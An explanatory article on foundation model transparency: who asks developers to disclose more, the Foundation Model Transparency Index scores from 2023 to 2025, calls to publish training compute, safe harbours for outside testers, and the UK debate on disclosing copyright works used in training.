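# Who asks foundation model developers to disclose more, what they want and why

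## Foundation models, what can be disclosed about them, and who asks

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that an organisation trains on broad data and that it or others can then adapt to many uses. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose it because such a model is unfinished in itself but serves as the common base for many specialised ones. They thought "language model" too narrow, since some of these models work with images or other data, and rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides how much adaptation is still needed. European Union law, however, uses the term "general-purpose AI model".

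Most of the training needs no human labelling. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence, has the model guess it, and adjusts the model to improve its next guess. After an enormous number of guesses, the model can do passably on many tasks that nobody explicitly trained it for. Developers usually add further training, in which people write sample answers or rate the model's own.

All this takes vast amounts of data and computing power, while adapting a finished model can take no more than typed instructions. As a result, a few developers, the organisations that train and release foundation models, supply thousands of deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build products on them. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, soon powered a tutor at Khan Academy, a fraud detector at the payments company Stripe and a project to preserve the Icelandic language. Neither deployers nor their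 customers see the models being made, yet Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that every product adapted from a flawed model inherits the flaw.

Outsiders therefore depend on disclosure for much of what they want to know. Disclosure here means giving specified information to a specified recipient. It is one means to transparency, which is how much outsiders can learn of what they need to know about a developer and its models.

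### Inputs, model and use

The facts developers are asked to disclose come from different stages of a model's life. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no tests, called indicators. It grouped these into the inputs to a model, the model itself and its use after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote many of the indicators but kept the three stages.

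The inputs are chiefly data, labour and compute. A developer could name its largest sources of licensed material, or name the program that collects its web pages and explain how a website can refuse it. It could publish the pay and location of its data workers, who write, label, rate or filter training material. It could also state how much electricity and water the training run used, and its training compute, which is the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies have published such figures and then stopped. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity for the 2024 edition of the index, but Wan and colleagues found no equivalent figures in 2025.

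The simplest fact to disclose about the model itself is its size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training. A developer could also report the model's scores on tests of ability and how far its training data overlapped with those tests. The overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions may score well because it has memorized the answers. On risks, the developer could report which dangers it tested for, what it found, and whether anyone from outside ran tests before release.

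Disclosures about use cover customers, policies and effects. The 2025 indicators in this category include the five largest government contracts for a model, the number of monthly users of each main product, and how often the developer enforces its rules against misuse.

Only the developer and its suppliers know what went into the training data or what the data workers earned. Outsiders can learn about a model's abilities more easily, since anyone with access can test it. How much a developer knows about use depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own or rented computers and gives customers access over the internet can see the traffic. A company that publishes the weights, the file of trained parameters, lets others run the model where it cannot monitor them. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that companies of the first kind did not report more about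 use than those of the second, even though they can see more of it.

### From datasheets to the GPT-4 report

The written forms for disclosing such facts mostly date from 2018, when researchers proposed making documentation a routine part of machine learning. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Whoever assembled a dataset would answer questions about why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected the data, what they paid the collectors, and whether the people in the data knew and consented. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wrote them mainly for dataset makers, who would have to think about their choices, and for people deciding whether to use a dataset.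 Policymakers and the people whose data was included were secondary readers. Gebru and colleagues did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, so readers still had to trust the person who filled it in.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, made a similar proposal for language technology. They were concerned about systems developed with one population's language and then applied to another's. A data statement would help reduce exclusion and bias, and would make researchers more precise about how far their results generalise.

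Model cards shifted attention from the data to the finished model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its test results for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. They had seen companies sell face-analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a fault discovered only after the software was in use. They expected software developers to consult the card when designing a product, and people affected by a model to use it when seeking a remedy.

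Mitchell and colleagues' template already gave developers some room to withhold. They wrote that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and that developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. Two pages can cover the likely uses of a model with one job, but a foundation model has too many likely uses for a short list.

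OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, contains a lot about what the model can do and almost nothing about what went into it. It gives results for dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of human candidates, and discloses that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI described the risks in a long system card, now the usual name for a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from others, and had then tuned the model with human feedback. It declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware, the training compute or how the dataset was constructed. The size of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was public, at 175 billion parameters.

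OpenAI's reasons for withholding these facts were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, but it did not say which reason applied to which fact. The first is a reason to keep facts from rivals, and the second is a reason to keep them from people who might misuse them. Neither obviously rules out telling a government office that is bound to secrecy. OpenAI planned to give further technical details to some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh the two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

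Developers have not published steadily less since then. The average index score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though the organisers changed their procedure in 2024 and the indicators in 2025.

### Four recipients

A developer can publish a fact or share it privately with a regulator, a customer or an approved researcher. An approved researcher is an outsider who gets access that the general public does not have.

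Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out what developers must disclose to regulators, deployers and the public. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and hand over that documentation when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Regulators must keep what they receive confidential. The developer must also give deployers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of free and open-source models need not prepare the documents for regulators or deployers unless the model falls into the Act's class of models with systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

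Approved researchers are not on that list. The nearest precedent comes from social media. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes how the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with external researchers. The paper explains that this matters because social media companies had published transparency reports for years but seldom gave outsiders enough access to check them, so the figures could be wrong without anyone knowing. Researchers' access to foundation models has largely depended on the developer's goodwill. Two of the 2025 indicators concern such access. One is whether a developer has a procedure for giving outsiders free credits to use its model, and the other is whether it discloses if it offers any specialised access.

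A disclosure's possible effects depend on who receives it. A regulator can open an investigation, a customer can choose another supplier, and a researcher can try to reproduce a test result. Individual members of the public can do less, but they include journalists, voters and people who may have a legal claim. Only publication reaches people nobody thought to include as recipients, though it also reaches competitors.

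Recipients also differ in how well they can understand and use the material. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Fifty-three percent of the builders and 49 percent of the policy group agreed that current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 28 percent of the users. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. The policy figure is uncertain because the group was small and the researchers recruited many of its members through their own contacts. People can also be satisfied without being well informed. Still, the gap between builders and users is wide, and it is what one would expect if technical staff write the documents for other technical staff.

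Several proposals therefore give different recipients different information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that companies at the 2024 Seoul summit signed commitments that favour public transparency and reserve further detail for trusted actors, including their home governments. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) would share data on users' demographic groups only with auditors and public agencies. For models that developers run inside the company, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes high-level public statements combined with redacted reports and secure audits.

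When a developer discloses material only to a chosen recipient, everyone else must rely on that recipient to read it and act on it. An illustrator who wants item-level disclosure, detailed enough to show whether one particular picture was in the training data, learns nothing from a file that a regulator keeps confidential. In the 2023 index, Bommasani and colleagues maintained that the public is entitled to the information behind each of their indicators, and that an audit is not always a good substitute for publication. As a compromise, they said that developers should at least give regulators what they refuse to publish, and that independent auditors could work under non-disclosure agreements, provided that the developer does not choose them.

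### Who asks

The most convenient overview of the groups that want disclosure is "Calls for transparency", an appendix to the same team's 2023 index. The team advocates disclosure itself, and the appendix ends by urging companies to heed these calls. It dates from October 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. It is a good guide to who was asking, but not to how strongly they asked or what they have obtained since. The groups and their aims are as follows.

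- Governments want consumers to be able to choose sensibly and experts to be able to judge the risks. Canada's voluntary code, for instance, commits its signatories to describing the types of data on which they trained a system.
- International organisations want companies to respect human rights and people to have a way of contesting what an AI system decides about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the right to challenge an outcome into its AI principles in 2019.
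- Developers want customers to use their models safely, and those that publish their weights also present openness as a merit of their products. AI21 Labs, Cohere and OpenAI jointly recommended in June 2022 that developers publish usage guidelines and document known weaknesses. The passages in the appendix do not mention size, compute or data, so OpenAI's refusal nine months later did not contradict them.
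- Researchers want to study the models and check developers' claims independently. Besides datasheets and model cards, they have pressed for better tools and legal backing for outside audits.
- Civil society organisations want to foresee harm and hold someone to account for it. A statement by 123 of them asked the EU to make developers or users report the environmental impact of AI systems, and to make public every use of AI by a public authority.
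- Labour groups want better conditions for data workers. In July 2023 members of the African Content Moderators Union petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and other companies. They said that their contracts had not properly described the work, which included reading and sorting descriptions of sexual and graphic violence for ChatGPT.

Creators appear in the appendix alongside the labour groups. At a US Federal Trade Commission workshop in October 2023, they asked for consent, credit and compensation, and one participant argued that without transparency they could not tell how much of their work the companies had taken. Many of them are rightsholders, meaning they own the copyright in a work, so they may have a legal claim as well as a grievance.

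The appendix uses a loose definition of a call for transparency. It includes a remark by Amazon that its cloud business writes contracts in plain language, and a clause in which OpenAI says it expects honesty and transparency from its suppliers. Neither would reveal anything about a model. General approval of transparency is common. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found that 85 percent mentioned it. There is much less agreement on proposals that specify what should be disclosed and to whom.

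## Academic researchers and the measurement of disclosure

Academic researchers have three main uses for disclosure, each requiring different information. They want to check the results developers publish, work out what is making AI models better, and give journalists, legislators and customers evidence to hold companies to account.

Researchers need the most detail when they want to check a developer's results. To repeat a test of a model's abilities, they need access to the model, the test questions, the exact wording of the instructions and the program that marked the answers, because small changes in any of these can alter the score. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that 12 of 13 developers published ability tests for their main models. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them, and only IBM did so for tests of risk. To rebuild a model from scratch, researchers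 would also need its training data and training code. Only IBM released its training code.

Researchers who want to explain progress in AI need fewer facts, mainly how much computing power, data and money went into each model. But they need them from many developers, because they compare models with one another and over time.

People who want to hold companies to account mostly need answers they can compare across companies, such as whether one company discloses something its rivals withhold. For newer risks, they also need to see the evidence behind a company's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that it is too early to talk of auditing companies' claims about losing control of AI, because companies make few claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring the risk. Cotra concluded that nobody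 can develop safety standards while relying on judgements made in private.

### How the index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly serves the third purpose. In 2023 its organisers searched earlier research on AI and other digital technologies for facts that a transparent developer would publish, and turned them into 100 indicators, 32 about inputs, 33 about the model and 35 about its use. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company's score is the number of facts it discloses to the required standard. Equal weights make the score easy to understand, but they treat trivial and important facts alike. In 2025 a company earned one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies did, and one point for publishing its training compute, which two did.

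The organisers then chose companies and scored each on one flagship model. In 2023 they searched for public information using a fixed protocol, and two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 scores and settled those by discussion. Bommasani and colleagues sent the results to the companies before publication. All ten replied, and eight contested some of their scores.

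To earn the single point for the model size indicator in 2023, a developer had to state the number of parameters in each component of the model to at least one significant figure, so "70 billion" would pass but "hundreds of billions" would not. Meta earned the point because it had published the size of Llama 2. OpenAI had withheld the size of GPT-4 and did not earn it, and its reasons for withholding the figure did not affect the score.

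The index's organisers have twice changed how they collect information. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on all 100 indicators themselves. The organisers had worried about overlooking facts scattered across the internet, and they wanted to let companies disclose information they had never published. The finished reports were public, including any new information in them.

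In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports, and the organisers compiled reports for the other six, with an AI agent searching alongside them. For the average company, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators and missed some on 8, and the organisers still had to discard material that only looked relevant. Every company then saw its draft scores and could respond. These exchanges raised the 2025 average score by almost ten points, from about 31.

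### Three sets of scores

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Lowest | Highest | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Amazon, 12 | Meta, 54 | The organisers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Adept, 33 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint developers), 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 | IBM, 95 | Seven companies; the organisers for the other six |

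The 2024 edition used the same indicators as 2023, so a change in the questions cannot explain the rise. Much of the rise came from new information that companies supplied when asked. The average company did so on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. New information made up roughly half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in seven months. OpenAI gained one point, for explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because it was inaccurate.

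Companies gave the organisers several reasons for not disclosing the rest. Some feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others did not have the information, for example because a cloud provider held the energy figures. Large companies also struggled to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on a release. A law that compels disclosure could overcome this internal disagreement, but it would not supply energy figures that the developer had never received.

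### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score dropped by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. The companies, the way of collecting information and the indicators all changed over the same period. The published scores allow at least a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to the drop.

Nearly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score came from the change in which companies were included. The nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

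The share of companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74 percent of those approached in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Of the nine companies in both editions, Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports, and their scores fell by 5 and 37 points respectively. The other seven wrote their own reports both times, and their average score fell only from 56 to 54.

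Mistral's case is complicated because its flagship also changed from a model with published weights to one without. Companies that decline to write a report may also simply be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators on which a company's own report should make little difference, such as whether it has released the model's weights or a log of changes. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others scored 3.5. The gap was much wider over the whole index, at 54 points against 25, so it reflects both real differences between the companies and the method. None of the four newcomers wrote its own report, so it is impossible to know how much higher they would have scored with one.

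The indicators changed most. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the organisers derived the other 36 from old ones by rewording, splitting or merging them. In the earlier editions, a developer could earn separate points for disclosing its model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture. In 2025 these became one indicator, and a developer had to disclose all five to earn the point. A developer that kept disclosing all of these except size would have gone from four points to none.

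Some changes made points easier to get. The new edition covered only the five largest sources of data, whereas earlier editions had covered all of them. A company could also earn a point by explaining that it lacked the information and naming the supplier that had it. IBM raised its score by 31 points and Writer by 16 under the new rules.

Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its compute provider. Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Meta's score fell by 29 points, even though it wrote its own report for the scoring in both years.

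The drop from 58 to 41 is therefore a poor guide to how companies' behaviour changed. Meta clearly became more secretive and OpenAI probably did. There is little sign of a general collapse in disclosure among the companies that kept taking part, although fewer companies were willing to do so. EU law requires public summaries of training data, which Wan and colleagues expected to raise scores in the 2026 edition. They had aligned some indicators with the EU's template in advance.

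### What the scores leave out

The index gives credit only for public disclosure. A developer gets no credit for giving a detailed file to a regulator, and some companies told the organisers in 2024 that they disclose much more to their customers than they publish. A high score also depends partly on a company's willingness to fill in a long form. In 2025 the organisers supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the samples.

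IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but it is weaker evidence that the largest developers could do so without losing more than IBM did. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. The companies thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation in scores to companies' choices, since nothing in the market forces them to be so secretive. But a company with a leading model has more trade secrets to lose, and companies that sell mainly to businesses, as IBM does, also tend to score higher.

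A disclosed figure can also be wrong. In its 2024 report, Writer said that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 chip-hours. Running that many chips for 74 days would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the reported total. There may be a simple explanation, such as a run that used half the chips at a time. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because Writer published the number of chips and days as well as the total.

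The organisers disclose their ties to companies they score. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the index's leaders, joined Google in October 2025. They say that these ties did not affect the results and that they finalised the scores before Klyman moved. Readers can partly check whether the ties affected the scores, because the organisers publish each company's answers, its scores and the reasons for them.

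### A standard report for every developer

An index depends on outsiders to collect the facts every year. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 paper by much of the same team, proposed that developers collect and publish them in regular reports based on the 100 indicators. The proposal drew on the experience of social media.

A developer writes a system card when it releases a model and decides what to include, such as which tests to describe. For the proposed transparency reports, someone independent of the developers would specify the contents, and every developer would answer the same questions in the same format. Under the proposal, developers would also put all the information in one place, explain the context of each figure and say how they calculated their statistics, so two companies that count "users" differently, for instance, would at least have to disclose the difference.

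The reports would also cover more than system cards do, adding the data, labour and compute behind the model, and what happened after release. Because developers would publish the reports regularly, readers could follow later changes in use and enforcement.

A fixed list of questions also makes refusals visible. Readers who have never seen a system card that mentions training data may not notice when one omits it. In the 2025 index, however, Anthropic had to answer each question, and for 27 of the 100 it replied that the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that attackers could tamper with its data sources.

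The organisers describe the reports that companies wrote for the 2024 index as rudimentary versions of the proposal. The reports have the common format and the independent list of questions, but they depend on companies volunteering, and only seven did so in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere were among those that declined. One company told the organisers that it was too busy, and another that it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

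### The call to publish training compute

Other researchers have asked for far fewer than 100 facts. Bachler (2026), writing with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, called for companies to be required to publish one figure, the training compute of their models. Their article, *AI leaders say they want transparency*, appeared in December 2026 on Our World in Data, a website that charts global trends.

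The article divides the causes of AI progress into compute and "know-how", meaning better ways of designing and training models. More compute requires advanced chips, which very few factories make, as well as power plants and grid connections, which can take years to build. If most progress has come from compute, these limits could slow it down. If it has come mostly from know-how, which has no such bottlenecks, AI abilities could keep improving very quickly and leave governments little time to react.

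When a developer's new model does far better on tests than its last one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from know-how unless they know how much compute each model took. If both took the same amount, the whole improvement would be due to know-how. If the new model took ten times as much, researchers could subtract the improvement that a tenfold increase has usually brought and attribute only the rest to know-how.

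Academic researchers currently rely largely on estimates of training compute by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* takes the figure from the developer's publications where possible. Otherwise, Epoch AI's researchers estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. They grade each result as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* defines these grades as 90 percent confidence intervals, so the true figure should fall outside even the widest range about one time in ten.

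Many models have no estimate at all. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart for this reason, and that most of the missing ones are leading models. Almost none of the leading models of the past year has even a crude estimate. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but other developers may have exceeded it without saying so.

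The estimates that exist often rest on little information. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI started from the company's comment that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and estimated training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it inferred compute from the model's test scores. That may be a reasonable guess, but researchers can't use it to separate the effect of compute from that of know-how, because it assumes the link between compute and performance that they are trying to measure.

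Uncertainty of this size also matters for the law. Legislators use training compute to decide which models to regulate because, as Epoch AI notes, it is a useful proxy for ability. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on the most advanced models uses 10²⁶.

If researchers estimate a hypothetical model's training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, with a possible error of a factor of 30, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. At the bottom of this range, the model would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds. At 5 × 10²⁵ it would exceed only the EU's, and at the top it would exceed both. A researcher checking whether the developer was obeying the law could not establish which law applied. An estimate accurate to a factor of 3 would run from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which would show that the model exceeded the EU's threshold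 but not whether it exceeded California's.

Bachler and Ritchie both stress that companies already have the number. Ritchie adds that they need it for regulators and could publish it the same day. Asking for it is therefore a better test of companies' sincerity than asking for something like a public system for reporting security incidents, because a company can always reply that it needs more time for that.

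In its answers for the 2025 index, Google explained its refusal to disclose training compute by saying that this figure, together with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. That argument is mainly about the combination, and Our World in Data's writers are asking only for training compute. It still has some force, because the EU now requires developers to publish a data summary, and each further fact makes their methods easier to work out.

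One reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new chip. Companies could agree on a counting method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has one, which Google said it endorsed. Differences between chips matter more for cost than for the number of calculations. The type of operation can still vary, though. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that for some older models its researchers count operations on whole numbers instead of floating-point operations. Such an inconsistency would do far less damage than a 30-fold error.

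A bigger limitation is that training compute leaves out the experiments that produce know-how. IBM reported spending $10 million on Granite, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run and much of the rest on preparing data, trying out settings and further training. The 2025 index therefore has separate indicators for the compute of the final run and for the total including research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among activities, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Such a breakdown would show how much a company invests in finding better methods, but researchers studying the causes of progress also need to know how much compute went into each model, which the breakdown would not reveal.

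### Access and legal protection for outside testers

Even when developers disclose numbers, researchers still want to test the models themselves. Safety researchers often try to make a model break its rules, for example by prompting it to give dangerous instructions. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid this, and a researcher who does it anyway may lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit under laws against unauthorised computer access.

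Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies worried about impostors could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, and would offer an appeal to anyone they suspended. The idea came from computer security, where many companies already promise not to take legal action against people who responsibly report flaws in their software.

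Protection from lawsuits does not ensure that anyone acts on a report. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, so that developers can quickly understand and reproduce them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include legal protection. A shared system would pass reports on to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same trick often works on models from several developers, so a researcher who tells only one of them leaves users of the others exposed.

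Some developers have adopted parts of this. The 2025 index added indicators on rewards for people who find flaws, a clear procedure for reporting them, and the developer's policy on legal action against good-faith testers. These belong to a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, of which the average company satisfied 43 percent. IBM satisfied all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI satisfied none. OpenAI had published detailed terms for its reward programme, but Anthropic had left out key terms of its own. The indicator on legal action requires a company only to state its policy, so a point there does not necessarily mean researchers are safe from being sued.

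Five of the 13 companies (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer) had published a procedure for giving outside researchers free use of their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone deeper access and roughly how many people had it. Free use lets researchers query a model more, but not examine its training data or the company's internal test results.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as its allocation of compute. This could answer questions that no published report can, but it would do little for a doctoral student who finds a flaw from outside. That student would still have to rely on the company's terms of service and its policy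 on legal action.

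## Creators, publishers and privacy groups on training data

A novelist or photographer usually wants to know whether a developer used a particular work, while researchers can learn a good deal from totals, such as the amount of data or computing power that went into a model. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argued that transparency is useful to rightsholders chiefly when it lets them find out whether a developer used their work.

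Rightsholders have practical reasons for wanting to know whether developers used their work. An author who learns that a developer copied her book can ask a lawyer whether she has a claim, and sue if she does. She can also offer the developer a licence or demand payment for past use, and the developer can no longer deny having the book. Publishers with large catalogues hope for a bigger licensing market. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026 quotes evidence from the Publishers Association, which cited an estimate that AI developers spend 0.1 percent of their budgets on licensing. The association expected that share to grow if owners could enforce copyright more easily.

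### From a kind of source to a single work

How much a rightsholder can do depends on how much detail developers disclose about their training data. This applies, for example, to a novelist with one book in print and a few stories in an online magazine.

The least detailed disclosure names only the kinds of sources used. For GPT-4, OpenAI said it used publicly available data and data licensed from others. This tells a novelist that the developer may have used her work, which she probably suspected already. Such a disclosure is more useful for ruling sources out. If a developer states that it used no audio, a record company can rule out that the model was trained on its recordings.

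The next level of disclosure is naming the datasets. For GPT-3, OpenAI named a filtered version of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), a smaller set of web text called WebText2, English Wikipedia and two collections of books. A name helps only if outsiders can examine the dataset. Anyone can check whether Common Crawl holds a given page, though not whether the page passed OpenAI's filter. OpenAI called the book collections Books1 and Books2 and did not list their contents, so the novelist still could not tell whether they included a particular book.

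Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books that outsiders could inspect, as a source of training data. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors relied on this disclosure when they sued Meta that July.

A list of web domains suits organisations that publish on their own sites. A newspaper could find its domain on the list and check whether the developer had ignored its refusal to let AI companies collect its pages. A novelist who had published stories in a magazine could find the magazine's domain, but not which stories the developer took. She would also miss a pirated copy of her book on a site she had never heard of. Illustrators who post on large shared platforms would learn very little.

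If developers disclosed full web addresses, a novelist could check whether they had collected the pages with her stories on them. Some dataset providers already distribute links to works instead of the works themselves. But a page can change after a developer copies it, the same story can appear at several addresses, and a book that came in a bulk file may have no address.

Only item-level disclosure would let an author check whether her book was in the training data, regardless of where the copy came from. Buick describes a list giving each item's title, author, date of publication and web address, if it has one, but warns that these details are often wrong or missing, especially for material collected from the web.

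A developer could also make the dataset itself public, as a few have done. Buick thinks this is unworkable for most models, partly because it would give the developer's competitors every licensed work and expose any personal data. The developer could instead limit access to people who apply and prove their identity, but it would then have to run a system for checking them.

Even an author who knows for certain that their work was used for training may not win in court. Disclosure helps people enforce existing copyright law, but countries differ on whether that law allows training without permission. In the Silverman case, the authors knew which dataset Meta had used. The judge still ruled for Meta on the training itself in June 2025, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books.

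### Consent, credit and payment

Creators want more than a list of the works used in training. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop of October 2023, they called for consent, which generally meant that developers should ask before training on their work, according to Inside Global Tech's *FTC Holds Roundtable Discussion on the Creative Economy and Generative AI* (2023). They also wanted credit, payment and labels on AI output. IAPP's *Notes from the FTC's Creative Economy and Generative AI roundtable* reports that some writers had already traced their work to training data. They had not put it on public sites themselves, and found that it had come from web scrapers and sites hosting pirated copies.

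Some companies had begun to let artists opt out of having their work used for training. Participants told the FTC that this left creators to monitor a fast-changing market, did nothing about past training, and was hard to use when developers did not disclose what they had taken. Under an opt-out system, creators need disclosure to know which companies to refuse. If developers had to ask permission first, creators would learn this from honest developers' requests, and disclosure would mainly help to catch developers who had not asked.

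The workshop is good evidence of what organised creators wanted, but not of what a fair policy would be. According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, objected that the FTC should hear from many more kinds of people before reporting on the creative economy. FTC staff noted that many of the complaints were outside the agency's powers.

### The British campaign for a legal duty

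In late 2024 the UK government proposed to let developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026).

Their allies tried to add a disclosure duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a wide-ranging bill already before Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, moved amendments to make developers disclose the copyright works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this several times in the spring of 2025, and the elected House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it each time. Ministers did not want to legislate before they had worked through the consultation. In June the Lords gave way and accepted a compromise without the duty on developers that creators had asked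 for. Fairhurst (2026) explains in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the compromise instead obliged the government to publish a report on copyright and AI.

The government published that report in March 2026. Of those who answered its consultation, 81 percent preferred a rule requiring licences for AI training in all cases. Many of them said that UK law already gave them the rights they needed but that they could not easily use those rights, and they wanted transparency so they could enforce them. More than 90 percent agreed that developers should disclose the content they trained on, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary. Neither figure is a reliable measure of public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and the creative industries had campaigned hard.

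The 90 percent also includes respondents who disagreed about how detailed disclosure should be. Creative businesses wanted mandatory standards, while technology companies supported voluntary, less detailed disclosure, which might mean little more than naming kinds of source. A House of Lords committee had sided with the creators earlier that month. It called for a law requiring detailed disclosure, some of it made confidentially to a regulator, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The government dropped its preference for an opt-out but put off a decision on disclosure.

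The following month, Edward Phelan started a parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, calling for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works used in training "in enough detail for creators to identify use of their work". Creators could then enforce their rights, negotiate licences and be fairly paid. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which entitled it to a government reply. It had 10,463 after the reply appeared, short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate.

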